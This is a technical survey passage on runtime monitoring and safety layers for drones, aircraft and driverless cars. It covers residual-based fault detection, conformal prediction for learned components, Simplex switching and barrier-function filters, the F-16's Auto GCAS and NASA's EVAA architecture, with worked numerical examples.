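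The Volocopter project tested its monitors in four stages: on recorded logs, on a simulated aircraft, on the real flight hardware with simulated or replayed data, and in test flights of a cargo drone that carries up to 200 kg. According to *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, the specification has to stay the same after the first stage, because any change would invalidate the earlier evidence that it was correct. The data formats changed at every stage, so the engineers put a translation layer between the aircraft and the monitor and changed only that. One of their specifications checks that a remote-control system switches to its secondary controller within 200 milliseconds of losing the main one. Another estimates how long the drone has before it breaches its geofence. Not every monitor was flown, but each ran in at least two of the four stages.

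Schirmer also flew a monitor on a mission with ten waypoints. The drone had to stay within 10 m of its planned path, pass within 5 m of each waypoint, and take no more than 30 seconds between waypoints. It kept to the path throughout, so a monitor that checked only its distance from the path would have found no problems. Schirmer's monitor flagged two: the drone was late at one waypoint and never came close enough to the last.

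In a set of DLR simulations, a geofence monitor detected breaches correctly, but its threshold sometimes left too little room for the aircraft to descend. When the monitor detected a breach, it ended the flight, and the aircraft had to reach the ground within a buffer zone. Two fixed-wing designs with parachutes always landed inside their 400 m buffer. A gyrocopter, which descends on a freely spinning rotor, sometimes drifted out of its 1,200 m buffer in a strong breeze. Schirmer prefers to enlarge the buffer so that the monitor acts earlier; the alternative is to ban flights in such wind.

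### Comparing measurements with a prediction

The second kind of monitor uses residuals, which are the differences between sensor readings and the values a model predicts. The monitor predicts the current readings from the last known state and the commands sent since then. Noise keeps the residual slightly away from zero even when everything works, so the monitor raises an alarm only when the residual passes a threshold or fails a statistical test.

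The prediction can come from a second sensor. On superARTIS, the monitor integrates the accelerometer's readings twice to get position and compares the result with the position from the satellite receiver. A difference of more than 0.5 m triggers a warning. The comparison can't run for long without a reset, because small errors accumulate. A constant error of a in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½at² after t seconds. With a = 0.01 m/s², this reaches 0.5 m after ten seconds, even if the satellite receiver has no fault.

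A residual also doesn't show which of the two sources is wrong. To determine that, the monitor needs a third source or other evidence, such as the number of satellites in view. Baumeister and colleagues used this evidence in a check that warns when the receiver has had too few satellites more than 12 times in five seconds. They also replayed data from an aircraft pushed by hand across an enclosed yard, where reflected signals produced speed errors of up to 1.5 m/s. The checks on the satellite receiver alone recorded 113 violations, but many had the same cause, so the number of alarms is a poor measure of the number of faults.

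Every residual test depends on how much error the model allows. Zhai, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, in *Towards Intelligent Security for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, describe a monitor that takes two measurements of the drone's state and checks whether the drone could have got from the first to the second, given a bound on disturbances such as wind. If it could not, the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose the delivery drone holds 15 m/s and the model allows gusts to change its speed by 2 m/s in one second. A reading of 18 m/s one second later would raise an alarm, but a failing motor that slowed the drone to 14 m/s would not, because a gust could have done the same. A wider allowance for wind hides larger faults, and no test can detect them from those two measurements alone.

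Sometimes a monitor has no good model to compare the software's behavior with. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth pitched wildly as its autopilot followed essentially random data. The unit supplying the data had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but its software assumed that at most one could be faulty. Rushby doubts that a monitor could have checked this assumption directly, because identifying the faulty components is the hard part of fault tolerance. He proposes recording how the software behaves during testing and raising an alarm when it departs from that pattern in service. Since a departure may only reflect a situation that nobody tested, he suggests that logging it will often be wiser than acting on it.

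### Judging the output of a learned component

A neural network usually returns an answer for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data, so the third kind of monitor estimates whether a particular answer is reliable.

Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, built one for a simulated underwater vehicle with six thrusters. A neural network received the command and rotation speed of each thruster, plus the commanded change of heading. Once a second it chose one of 22 classes, which covered normal operation and various degrees of damage to particular thrusters. The monitor judged each choice as follows:

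1. A second network converts the input into a point in a space where examples of the same class lie close together.
2. For each class, the monitor divides the distance to that class's centre by the distance to the nearest other centre. A high score means the input would be a strange example of the class.
3. It compares the score with those of calibration examples that the networks did not train on. The share of calibration examples that are at least as strange is the p-value of the class.
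4. The p-value of the network's chosen class is its credibility. One minus the highest p-value among the other classes is its confidence.
5. An evaluator combines the two numbers and accepts or rejects the answer.

This method is a form of conformal prediction, which uses errors on past examples to judge how far to trust a new prediction. The evaluator accepts an answer when 0.9 × credibility − 0.3 × confidence is above −0.1, a formula the researchers found by searching for the best trade-off on test data. When confidence is close to 1, the rule rejects answers with a credibility below about 0.22, so despite the odd-looking negative weight on confidence, it mainly filters out inputs that resemble no class well.

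The published result is that recall rose from 84.05% to 98.37% and accuracy from 84.05% to 93.85%, while the evaluator rejected 12.54% of the answers. The two recall figures do not seem to measure the same thing. The numbers fit together if 98.37% is the share of the network's *correct* answers that the evaluator accepted, whereas 84.05% is simply the share of all answers that were correct. On that reading, 10,000 answers break down like this:

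| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 8,268 | 137 | 8,405 |
| Wrong answers | 478 | 1,117 | 1,595 |
| Total | 8,746 | 1,254 | 10,000 |

The total of 1,254 rejections matches the published rate. The evaluator caught 70% of the wrong answers and reduced the error rate among the answers the vehicle acted on from 16% to about 5.5%. This is a smaller improvement than near-perfect recall suggests, but it compares well with the usual shortcut of relying on the network's own certainty. Accepting only answers that the network scored above 0.99 meant rejecting 81% of all answers.

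When the evaluator rejected an answer, the vehicle continued as if it had no fault. This prevented mistaken repairs but left real faults untreated until a later answer passed. Since answers came every second, the wait was usually short, and the vehicle took 2.42 seconds on average to redistribute thrust after a fault. Redistributing thrust reduced the number of fault types in which every run failed from 8 to 2, out of 20 types of thruster fault tested.

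DLR took a simpler approach to monitoring a learned detector that looks for people at a landing site. A hexacopter carried a camera for the detector and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Each time the detector drew a box around a supposed person, an RTLola monitor checked whether conventional software had found an object in the matching part of the lidar image within the last 200 milliseconds. In the flight test, which used mannequins in place of people, the monitor confirmed correct detections and flagged a false one. The monitor can't catch a person the detector overlooks, because there is no box to check, and for a drone about to land, overlooking a person is more dangerous than a false detection.

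### False alarms, missed detections and delay

All three kinds of monitor can suffer from false alarms (warnings when there is no real problem), missed detections (real problems that trigger no warning) and detection delay (the time between the start of a problem and the alarm). Reducing one of these usually increases another.

Suppose a residual has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m when the sensors are healthy, and a fault shifts the average to 3 m. If the noise follows a normal distribution and is independent from one reading to the next, three possible rules perform as follows:

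| Alarm rule | False alarms per check | Missed detections per check |
|---|---|---|
| One reading above 2 m | 2.3% | 16% |
| One reading above 3 m | 0.13% | 50% |
| Two readings in a row above 2 m | 0.05% | 29% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults. Requiring two readings produces fewer false alarms and fewer misses than the 3 m threshold, but delays the alarm until the second reading. A miss at one check only postpones the alarm to a later check if the fault persists, but the monitor may never detect a brief fault.

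Even a low false-alarm rate per check adds up over a whole flight. At ten checks a second, the drone's 600-second flight has 6,000 checks, so a rate of 0.13% means about eight false alarms per flight. For only one flight in a hundred to have a false alarm, the rate would have to be about one in 600,000 checks.

Schirmer describes a common remedy, which is to raise an alarm only after more than ten consecutive violations. This suppresses brief glitches, such as a jump in satellite positioning data. At ten readings a second, it also delays the alarm by a second, during which the delivery drone and the oncoming drone get 30 m closer. The same filter would do no harm on the battery estimate, where problems develop over minutes.

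Even a monitor with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Assume that 1 flight in 1,000 has a fault, that the monitor detects 99% of faults, and that it raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy flights. In 100,000 flights:

- 100 flights have a fault, and the monitor detects 99 of them.
- 99,900 flights are healthy, and the monitor raises an alarm on 999 of them.
- Of the 1,098 alarms, 99 are real, which is about 9%.

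Catching more faults would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct, which would be only 9.1% even if the monitor caught every fault. Reducing false alarms to 0.1% of healthy flights would raise that share to about 50%. Alternatively, requiring a second monitor with the original error rates to agree would raise it to about 91%, but only if the two monitors' errors are independent. If the same gust of wind tends to cause false alarms in both, the second monitor adds little.

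Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what the alarm triggers. Ten unnecessary reductions in speed for each real fault may be acceptable, but ten unnecessary parachute landings would not be. Rushby describes how harmful a false alarm can be. In May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 rolled at more than 40 degrees a second as its pilots fought to regain control. The display system treated this correct reading as implausible and reset itself, blanking the screens when the pilots most needed them. The designers had set a limit that made sense in normal flight, but the monitor also applied it in an emergency.

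### Who checks the monitor

A short formal specification is easier to get right than a page of hand-written code, but engineers still make mistakes in it. Schirmer took ten monitor specifications based on interviews with DLR engineers. Their developers had tested them on flight logs and in simulation and considered them correct. For each monitor, he added assumptions about its inputs and properties that its outputs should always satisfy under those assumptions, then used an automatic solver to search for counterexamples.

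The method found errors in four of the ten specifications. One monitor calculated the fuel used instead of the fuel remaining. Another, meant to detect a frozen accelerometer, could raise an alarm at start-up because missing past readings defaulted to zero. In a fifth specification, which decided which of two sensors to trust more, the solver showed that both could be selected at 50%. According to Schirmer, the errors would have led to undetected failures. The method sometimes rejects a correct specification, but any specification it accepts satisfies the stated properties.

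Those properties are useful only if they express what people need. Goodloe gives the example of a driverless car that must not hit pedestrians. "Maintain five meters distance from any object in the vehicle path" is precise enough for a monitor, but it may not be what the safety expert meant, and no solver can determine whether it is. Goodloe therefore wants specifications to come from system-level requirements that domain experts have validated. Rushby would take them from the safety case, the documented argument that the vehicle is safe. Rushby adds that monitors should also check the argument's assumptions where they can.

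Translating a specification into a program can also introduce errors. The Copilot team generated random specifications and compared the resulting C programs with a simple reference interpreter, which exposed several bugs. They also used a proof tool to check that the C code computes what the specification defines, and a separate tool found a division by zero. The compiler that turns C into machine code could still introduce a mistake. A formally verified compiler exists, but it did not support many of the processors they used.

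A correct monitor can still fail along with the system it watches, or interfere with it. Goodloe's group isolates monitors in separate operating system partitions, much as Nesti and colleagues did with virtual machines. Isolation doesn't protect against bad data that the monitor and the system share, whether from a broken sensor or from an attacker who falsifies the monitor's inputs to trigger an unnecessary response.

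### Predicting violations when the simulator is imperfect

An alarm at 49 m of separation comes too late, so the monitor has to predict the violation. Goodloe lists trustworthy prediction among the field's open problems. Predictions are hard to trust because engineers often develop and calibrate the predictor in a simulator, which never matches real flight exactly.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap by applying conformal prediction to robustness values. In outline, a learned model predicts the rest of the flight, and the monitor calculates the robustness of the predicted flight. Engineers have already made the same calculation for a set of simulated flights and recorded how much the prediction overestimated the true robustness. The monitor subtracts a suitably large error,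 chosen from those records, from its new prediction to get a cautious lower limit.

Suppose the engineers have 99 simulated flights and want the limit to hold with 90% probability. If real flights followed the same distribution as simulated ones, the engineers could subtract the 90th smallest error from the predicted margin. To allow for a mismatch, they assume that the statistical distance between the two distributions is at most ε. One such measure, total variation distance, is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions assign to any event. With ε = 0.05, a limit that holds with 95% probability in simulation holds with at least 90% in reality, so the engineers subtract the 95th smallest error instead. If that error is 9 m and the predicted margin is 12 m, the limit is 3 m and the drone may continue. If the error were 14 m, the limit would be −2 m, which is too low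 to assure separation.

The guarantee depends on ε, which engineers can't get from the simulator. Only data from a particular aircraft's own flights can indicate how large ε should be for it in real weather. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ε is often not known exactly in advance and treat it as a setting for how cautious to be. In this example, ε must stay below 0.10, because at 0.10 the limit would have to hold in 100% of simulated flights, which no finite set of flights can establish. The 90% is also an average over flights, so the guarantee may hold overall while the limit fails much more often in rare conditions such as heavy gusts. Zhao and colleagues ran their experiments in a drone swarm simulator, and one of their examples of a mismatch is a drone that deliberately ignored the common plan.

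## Protection by keeping the system within safe limits

Protection limits what a vehicle can do so that it avoids harm even before anyone knows what is going wrong. If the delivery drone flies too fast towards a fence, the safety layer has to slow it down whether the planner has a bug, the camera has missed the fence or an attacker has changed the route. The right limit depends on the drone's position, its speed and how hard it can brake.

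### The highest safe speed near a fence

Suppose the drone can brake at 5 m/s², and the safety layer needs 0.2 seconds to read the sensors, decide and start braking. At a speed of v, the drone covers 0.2v metres during the delay and v²/(2 × 5) metres while braking. To stop within 15 m, it needs

0.2v + v²/10 ≤ 15

The solution is v ≤ −1 + √151, or about 11.3 m/s. At its cruising speed of 15 m/s, the drone needs 25.5 m to stop, so if it is still cruising 15 m from the fence, it can no longer avoid a collision.

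This calculation assumes that the drone's speed stays constant during the delay. A safety layer designed for an untrusted planner should not rely on that assumption, because the planner may be commanding the drone to accelerate towards the fence at that moment. If the drone can accelerate at 5 m/s², it gains 1 m/s in 0.2 seconds, and the highest safe speed drops to about 10.3 m/s.

### Safe sets in symbols

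Hobbs and colleagues express each requirement as a function φ(x) of the vehicle's state, x. As in signal temporal logic, the function is zero or positive when the vehicle meets the requirement. In the fence example, x consists of the drone's distance from the fence, d, and its speed towards the fence, v. The constraint set, C_A, contains every state that meets all the requirements. For the fence, φ(x) = d, so C_A includes the state of a drone one metre away and flying towards the fence at full speed.

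The safe set, C_S, is a part of C_A that the vehicle never leaves once it is inside, provided the right controller is in charge:

if x(t₀) is in C_S, then x(t) is in C_S for all t ≥ t₀

Mathematicians call such a set forward invariant. Its size depends on the controller and on the vehicle's physical limits, so a drone with weaker brakes has a smaller safe set. If the fence drone brakes at 5 m/s² with no delay, its safe set contains the states in which it is in front of the fence and

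h(x) = d − v²/10 ≥ 0

where h is the distance left over after an emergency stop. To confirm that a proposed set is forward invariant, engineers can check its edge. By Nagumo's theorem, it is enough (under some mathematical conditions) that h is never decreasing at any state where h = 0.

A short formula like this is rare. For an aircraft with many interacting variables, engineers may find no formula at all, or only one that leaves out many safe states. The safety layer can instead calculate safety on board by simulating, in each cycle, what would happen if the backup took over now. It counts the present state as safe if the simulated path meets every requirement and ends somewhere the vehicle can remain indefinitely, such as a hover for a drone, a circling pattern for a fixed-wing aircraft or a stable orbit for a spacecraft. This method adapts easily when the surroundings change, but the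 prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it extends.

### Switching and filtering

The Simplex switch leaves the primary controller's commands alone until the vehicle is close to the edge of the safe set, then replaces them completely. A safety filter instead changes each command as little as possible. In every cycle it looks for the command u that is closest to the one the primary controller requested, among all the commands that satisfy the control barrier condition:

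dh/dt ≥ −γh

The condition lets the safety margin h shrink no faster than γ times the margin that is left, where γ is a constant. This restricts very little when the margin is large, but the margin must stop shrinking when it reaches zero. If the vehicle always has at least one command that satisfies the condition, h is a control barrier function. The general form replaces γh with any increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero.

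For the fence drone, let a be its acceleration towards the fence. Then dh/dt = −v − va/5, and the condition becomes a ≤ 5(γh/v − 1). With γ = 0.5 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the filter allows the following:

| Distance to fence | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 20 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

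If the planner commands 1 m/s² at a distance of 20 m, the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead. A switch would pass the planner's command at that point, then brake at the full 5 m/s² when the margin was almost gone.

Filters give a smoother ride than switches and interrupt the task less abruptly. A switch can also chatter, flipping back and forth between controllers near the edge of the safe set, which wears out the actuators. But a filter needs a model of how each command changes h and must solve an optimisation problem in every cycle. A switch needs less computing power, which matters on small or old aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues add that human operators trust a simple, familiar manoeuvre more readily than one computed afresh each time.

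### Editing individual commands

Some controllers issue discrete commands such as "accelerate" or "brake", and a safety layer can edit these one at a time, a method called runtime enforcement. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) describe an enforcer that can suppress, delay or insert commands. Engineers write the requirement as a hybrid automaton, a model with several modes, equations for the motion in each mode and rules for switching between them. The equations let the enforcer predict a violation between two sensor readings and act before the next reading.

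In their example, a car with a faulty cruise control has to stay more than 10 m behind the car in front. It starts 95 m behind at 10 m/s, while the other car moves at about 14 m/s. The controller's commands would eventually bring it closer than 10 m. The enforcer changes them as follows:

- At 1 second the controller orders acceleration. The enforcer delays the order until 1.29 seconds, when the gap reaches 100 m.
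- At 5.22 seconds the gap has fallen below 100 m again and the controller has sent nothing new, so the enforcer inserts an order to hold speed.
- At 9 seconds the enforcer suppresses another order to accelerate, because the gap is only 79 m.
- At about 10.67 seconds it inserts an order to slow down.

Sarwar and colleagues require an enforcer to be sound, so that its output always satisfies the requirement, and transparent, so that it leaves acceptable commands unchanged. However, the automaton that engineers wrote defines which commands are acceptable. At 1 second, the car was slower than the one in front and about 89 m outside the forbidden zone, so accelerating posed no immediate danger. The enforcer still delayed the command to accelerate because the automaton allowed acceleration only at gaps above 100 m.

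The enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds per command on average, which is negligible when the controller sends one command a second. That average comes from one simulated sequence and does not set an upper limit on response time. The method works only for restricted classes of hybrid automata, because no algorithm can always determine which states the others might reach.

### The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system

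The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is a switch that has saved lives in service. It addresses crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. These account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* and Hobbs and colleagues describe how the system works:

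1. It reads the aircraft's position and motion from the navigation system and the shape of the ground from a digital map on board.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled to wings level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity.
3. It compares this path with the terrain plus a safety buffer.
4. If the path meets the buffered terrain, it takes control and flies the manoeuvre.
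5. It hands control back as soon as the aircraft is going to clear the ground.

The designers had to decide how late the system should act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the point where a recovery would just scrape the ground. If the system starts a manoeuvre within those 1.5 seconds, it does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

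The requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues consider this order critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, which would leave them with no protection. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, switch the system off or choose a smaller buffer for low-level flying. The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling.

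The May 2016 rescue of the unconscious student pilot over the Arizona desert shows why warnings alone are not enough. A recorded voice called "altitude, altitude" just before the aircraft fell through 11,000 feet, and "pull up" at around 8,000. The instructor radioed an order to recover at 12,500 feet, repeated it at 11,000 and shouted it at 9,000. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the instructor's third call. The student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled up harder than the system was pulling. According to Edwards Air Force Base, he and his instructor later met the system's testers in an auditorium named after Major Aaron George, who died with the photographer Judson Brohmer in 2001 when their jet, which did not have the system, flew into the ground.

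Popular Science reports two similar rescues, about six months apart, of pilots who had lost consciousness over the Nevada Test and Training Range. The US Navy's Super Hornet and Growler jets have had a system that warns the pilot and suggests how to recover but does not fly the manoeuvre (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers*, 2025). The Navy will now install Auto GCAS on both types, according to Aviation Week.

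By the latest count, the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in 2014. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave these figures when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, as reported in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The figures come from the manufacturer and include only successes, so calculating a success rate would also require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of such fatal crashes, but this describes its potential, and a dozen saves are too few to confirm it.

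### The safety argument

The case for trusting a switch like this one has four premises:

1. The backup is correct. From any state in the safe set, it keeps the vehicle in the safe set.
2. The monitor knows the vehicle's true state.
3. The switch comes early enough, while the vehicle is still in the safe set.
4. The backup is always available.

A vehicle that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, whatever the primary controller does. In each cycle, either the monitor passes a command that keeps the vehicle in the safe set, or the backup takes over and keeps it there. The vehicle then starts the next cycle in the safe set, and the same reasoning applies. The logic is sound, so critics have to show that a premise can fail or that the conclusion is weaker than it seems.

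Engineers prove the backup correct for a model of the vehicle, but the real vehicle may behave differently. Suppose a heavy parcel reduces the drone's braking to 4 m/s². At 11.3 m/s it now needs about 18 m to stop, so it hits a fence 15 m away even though the proof contains no mistake. Engineers usually respond by proving safety for the weakest braking and strongest wind they expect. With braking of 4 m/s², the highest safe speed drops to about 10.2 m/s. Each allowance makes the drone slower, and conditions can still be worse than assumed. Hobbs and colleagues also describe designs that need no advance proof of the backup, because the vehicle repeatedly calculates a complete safe path in flight and can always return to the most recent one. These calculations still depend on an accurate model.

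The second premise is never exactly true, because every sensor has some error. If the drone's position may be wrong by up to 2 m, the safety layer can treat the fence as 2 m closer, which lowers the speed limit to about 10.4 m/s. This works only while the error stays within the assumed bound, and a broken sensor or an attacker can push it past that bound. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a navigation failure that makes Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Auto GCAS therefore tests its hardware and software for faults and stays inactive if a subsystem it needs has failed. This is reasonable with a pilot on board, but it would leave the delivery drone's planner unsupervised. The drone needs a second backup that works without the failed sensor, such as a slow vertical descent.

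### How often the monitor has to check

A monitor reads its sensors at intervals, so the vehicle may cross the threshold just after one check and continue until the next. This threatens the third premise, and *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* builds the interval into its proofs. NASA's team proved a general rule that lets engineers establish the safety of the whole system from three facts:

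- The vehicle starts in a safe state, and either the switching condition allows the primary controller to run or the backup is able to take over.
- If the monitor checks at least every τ seconds, the vehicle stays safe under the primary controller, and whenever the check fails, the vehicle is in a state that the backup can handle.
- From any such state, the backup keeps the vehicle safe for as long as it runs.

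One of their examples is a drone that meets another aircraft head-on and moves sideways to avoid it. If neither aircraft flies faster than V, the drone can accelerate sideways at A, and the required separation is D, then the backup has to take over unless the gap is greater than

D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

The square root is the time the drone needs to move sideways by D. For the delivery drone, with V = 15 m/s, D = 50 m and a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s², the gap is 268 m if the monitor checks every 0.2 seconds and 292 m, or 24 m more, if it checks once a second. The formula assumes the other aircraft keeps flying straight.

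In another example, one drone follows another and brakes if it gets too close. While working on the proof, the team found that τ, the interval between checks, must not exceed the difference between the highest and lowest speeds divided by the braking rate. With speeds between 5 and 15 m/s and braking of 5 m/s², that limit is 2 seconds. The printed formula for the required gap seems to contain an error, because the gap it gives shrinks as checks become less frequent. With a one-second interval, a follower at 15 m/s gains 10 m on a leader at 5 m/s before the check and another 10 m while slowing down. It therefore needs 20 m on top of the minimum distance, but the printed formula gives 7.5 m. The theorem prover may contain the correct version, but an engineer who copied the formula from the paper would make the drone switch to braking too late.

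In the third example, a fixed-wing drone must stay inside a circular area. The zone where the primary controller may operate needs a buffer around it, at least as wide as the distance the drone can fly between two checks plus twice its turning radius.

Switching early also has a drawback, because the backup takes over in situations the primary controller would have handled. The 1.5-second limit in Auto GCAS is a compromise between switching too early and too late. More frequent checks let the system switch later without reducing safety, so they are often better than a wider margin.

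### Keeping a backup available

A correct backup can still be out of reach when the vehicle needs it. For example, the planner might fly the drone too far from the alternate pad to reach it on the remaining battery. Sarwar and colleagues formally require that, from every state that satisfies the property, at least one command leads to another state that satisfies it. If the vehicle can get into a state with no such command, no enforcer can guarantee the property.

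The safety layer should treat the loss of the last backup as a violation, and so block any command that would use up the last safe option, even if the command does no immediate harm. Having several backups also helps. Experimental versions of Auto GCAS for small drones and cargo aircraft can choose among three or more manoeuvres, and a popular rule is to wait until only one is still possible and then fly it. These measures don't help if the backup shares a motor or battery with the primary controller and that part fails. Only separate equipment, such as a parachute with its own power supply, can deal with that failure.

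In this conclusion, "whatever the primary does" covers the commands that pass through the switch, but not software that corrupts the monitor's memory, so designers isolate the monitor from the primary. NASA's proofs treat the primary controller as a black box but still assume that it cannot exceed certain speeds, so a trusted component or the vehicle's physical limits must enforce those maximum speeds. "Safe" also means only that the system meets the requirements engineers wrote down. A manoeuvre that avoids the ground could put an aircraft in the path of another. Engineers therefore combined Auto GCAS with a system that avoids mid-air collisions, so that the choice of manoeuvre can account for both dangers.

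### Letting the safety layer use learned perception

A car's safety layer can brake only for obstacles that have been detected. In most driverless cars, a neural network detects them, and that is the kind of component the safety layer is supposed to guard against. Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic Redundancy*, point out that these networks usually detect and classify objects in one step, so difficulty classifying an object can cause the car to miss it altogether. Their safety layer has a separate detector that uses lidar and conventional geometry to determine only whether something is there.

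The same group developed this approach into Perception Simplex. Its detector is certain to find an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. For example, if k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 m, the car detects an obstacle half a metre high from 20 m away. With the drone's braking and delay, it could then stop in time from about 13.2 m/s. If the neural network misses an obstacle that the lidar detector has found, the safety layer brings the car to a full stop. It also stops the car for obstacles beside the road or in the next lane, because it has no information about lanes.

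Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, let the safety layer use some of the network's outputs to avoid such stops. Whether it may use an output depends on how the function that produces it relates to the learned obstacle detector:

| Learned function | May the safety layer use it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: neither it nor the obstacle detector feeds the other | Yes | A fault in the learned obstacle detector cannot reach the safety layer through it |
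| Upstream: feeds the obstacle detector | No | One fault could mislead both the learned detector and the safety layer |
| Downstream: uses the obstacle detector's output | Excluded for now | It would create a loop that the proof does not cover |

Lane detection is independent in this sense. Synergistic Simplex brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away.

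Bansal and colleagues tested the designs in a driving simulator with a parked obstacle that the neural network was assumed to have missed. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the network alone crashed in all ten runs, while both Simplex designs stopped every time. When the obstacle was in the next lane, no car crashed. Perception Simplex completed the route in one run out of ten, and Synergistic Simplex in seven. The network alone completed all ten, taking about 10.5 seconds per run, while Synergistic Simplex took about 15 seconds in the runs it completed.

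In the new design, the safety layer can also send the planner an obstacle's location and request a new plan before braking. It accepts the new plan only if the plan passes its checks. In a second simulator, this allowed the car to complete 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. The team tested the two directions of communication separately because the first driving system could not accept such requests. All the obstacles were stationary, and the tests assumed that every sensor worked.

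The lane tests also assumed correct lane detection, the weakest point in the safety case. If lane detection places an obstacle in the wrong lane, the safety layer may release the throttle instead of braking. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, since it may drift into oncoming traffic, and that Perception Simplex gives no guarantee in that case either. They describe the added risk when both learned functions fail as marginal, but under their formulas it can be large. Suppose a lane-detection fault alone causes an accident 10% of the time, an obstacle-detection fault without protection from the safety layer does so 90% of the time, and a lane-detection fault prevents that protection half the time. If both functions fail, the chance of an accident is 10% with Perception Simplex and about 50% with Synergistic Simplex.

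How much this matters depends on how often the two functions fail together. Under the definition of independence, neither function can feed the other, but both can depend on the same camera or the same early layers of a network. Low sun on a wet road could hide the lane markings and the obstacle at once. Engineers would need to measure how often the functions fail together on real roads before relying on the design.

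## Response, recovery and the return to normal operation

After the safety layer brakes the delivery drone in front of a fence, the response is to choose and carry out a contingency, such as flying round the fence, diverting to the alternate pad or landing. Recovery then restores any function the drone has lost and returns authority (the right to command the motors) to the planner. Either software or a person can start a contingency. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests with small drones that allowed for both.

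### When monitors disagree

A vehicle with several monitors can receive conflicting instructions. For example, the traffic monitor may command a right turn while the terrain monitor prohibits one. NASA's Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) is designed to resolve such conflicts. It grew out of the F-16's Auto GCAS, and NASA developed it with the Federal Aviation Administration and the US Department of Defense.

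Mark Skoog, who led the work at NASA, explained the design in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021). A single algorithm that guarded against every hazard would become as hard to certify as the artificial intelligence it was supposed to check, so EVAA keeps the monitors separate:

1. Each monitor watches for one hazard, such as terrain, other aircraft or the edge of the permitted airspace.
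2. A monitor that predicts a violation requests a manoeuvre and calculates the consequence of not getting control. It takes the weights for this from a shared set of "rules of behaviour".
3. A component called the Moral Compass compares the consequences and gives control to the monitor with the highest one.
4. Once the danger has passed, control goes back to the mission software or the pilot.

The Moral Compass only picks the largest of several values. The ethical choices are in the weights, which EVAA leaves to a regulator or whoever has authority over the airspace, and which can change as the aircraft flies from a desert into a city. According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, the project's rules put people before property and property before the mission. They can allow the drone to be damaged or destroyed to avoid an aircraft with people on board. In *Trustworthy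 Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, Skoog accordingly classes a mid-air collision as loss of life and a collision with the ground as loss of property. That classification makes sense for an uncrewed aircraft over empty land, but it would be wrong for a piloted F-16 or a delivery drone above a crowded street.

Giving control to one monitor has a drawback, because the manoeuvre that best deals with the worst hazard may run into another. Suppose the delivery drone meets the oncoming drone with a crane to its right:

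| Manoeuvre | Closest distance to the other drone | Closest distance to the crane |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10 m | 60 m |
| Turn right | 90 m | 0 m |
| Turn left | 65 m | 120 m |

A traffic monitor acting alone would turn right, since that gives the most room, and the drone would hit the crane. Turning left satisfies both monitors. The system should therefore look first for a manoeuvre that satisfies every requirement, and use the ranking to decide which requirement to give up only if there isn't one. The first version of EVAA had no integration between monitors, so that the team could study how they interacted. Skoog's diagram of the second version lists "Non-Viable Maneuvers by Consequence" under the Moral Compass, which appears to address this problem.

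The first version began flying on a small drone in May 2017. Control passed among waypoint following, a geofence monitor and a ground-collision monitor as the drone flew near a 600-foot obstacle and a no-fly zone. The pandemic kept the team from completing flight tests of the later version, so they tested it extensively in simulators. NASA reports that this version avoided mid-air collisions at a rate well above the standards then under consideration for small drones, but gives no figure.

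EVAA also checks the data that the monitors use. In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog describe an integrity manager that tests each component's health and checks whether the measurements are consistent with the aircraft's motion. They add a second switch for when integrity degrades, so that the safety monitors can keep working in an emergency. Auto GCAS, by contrast, stays inactive when a subsystem it needs has failed.

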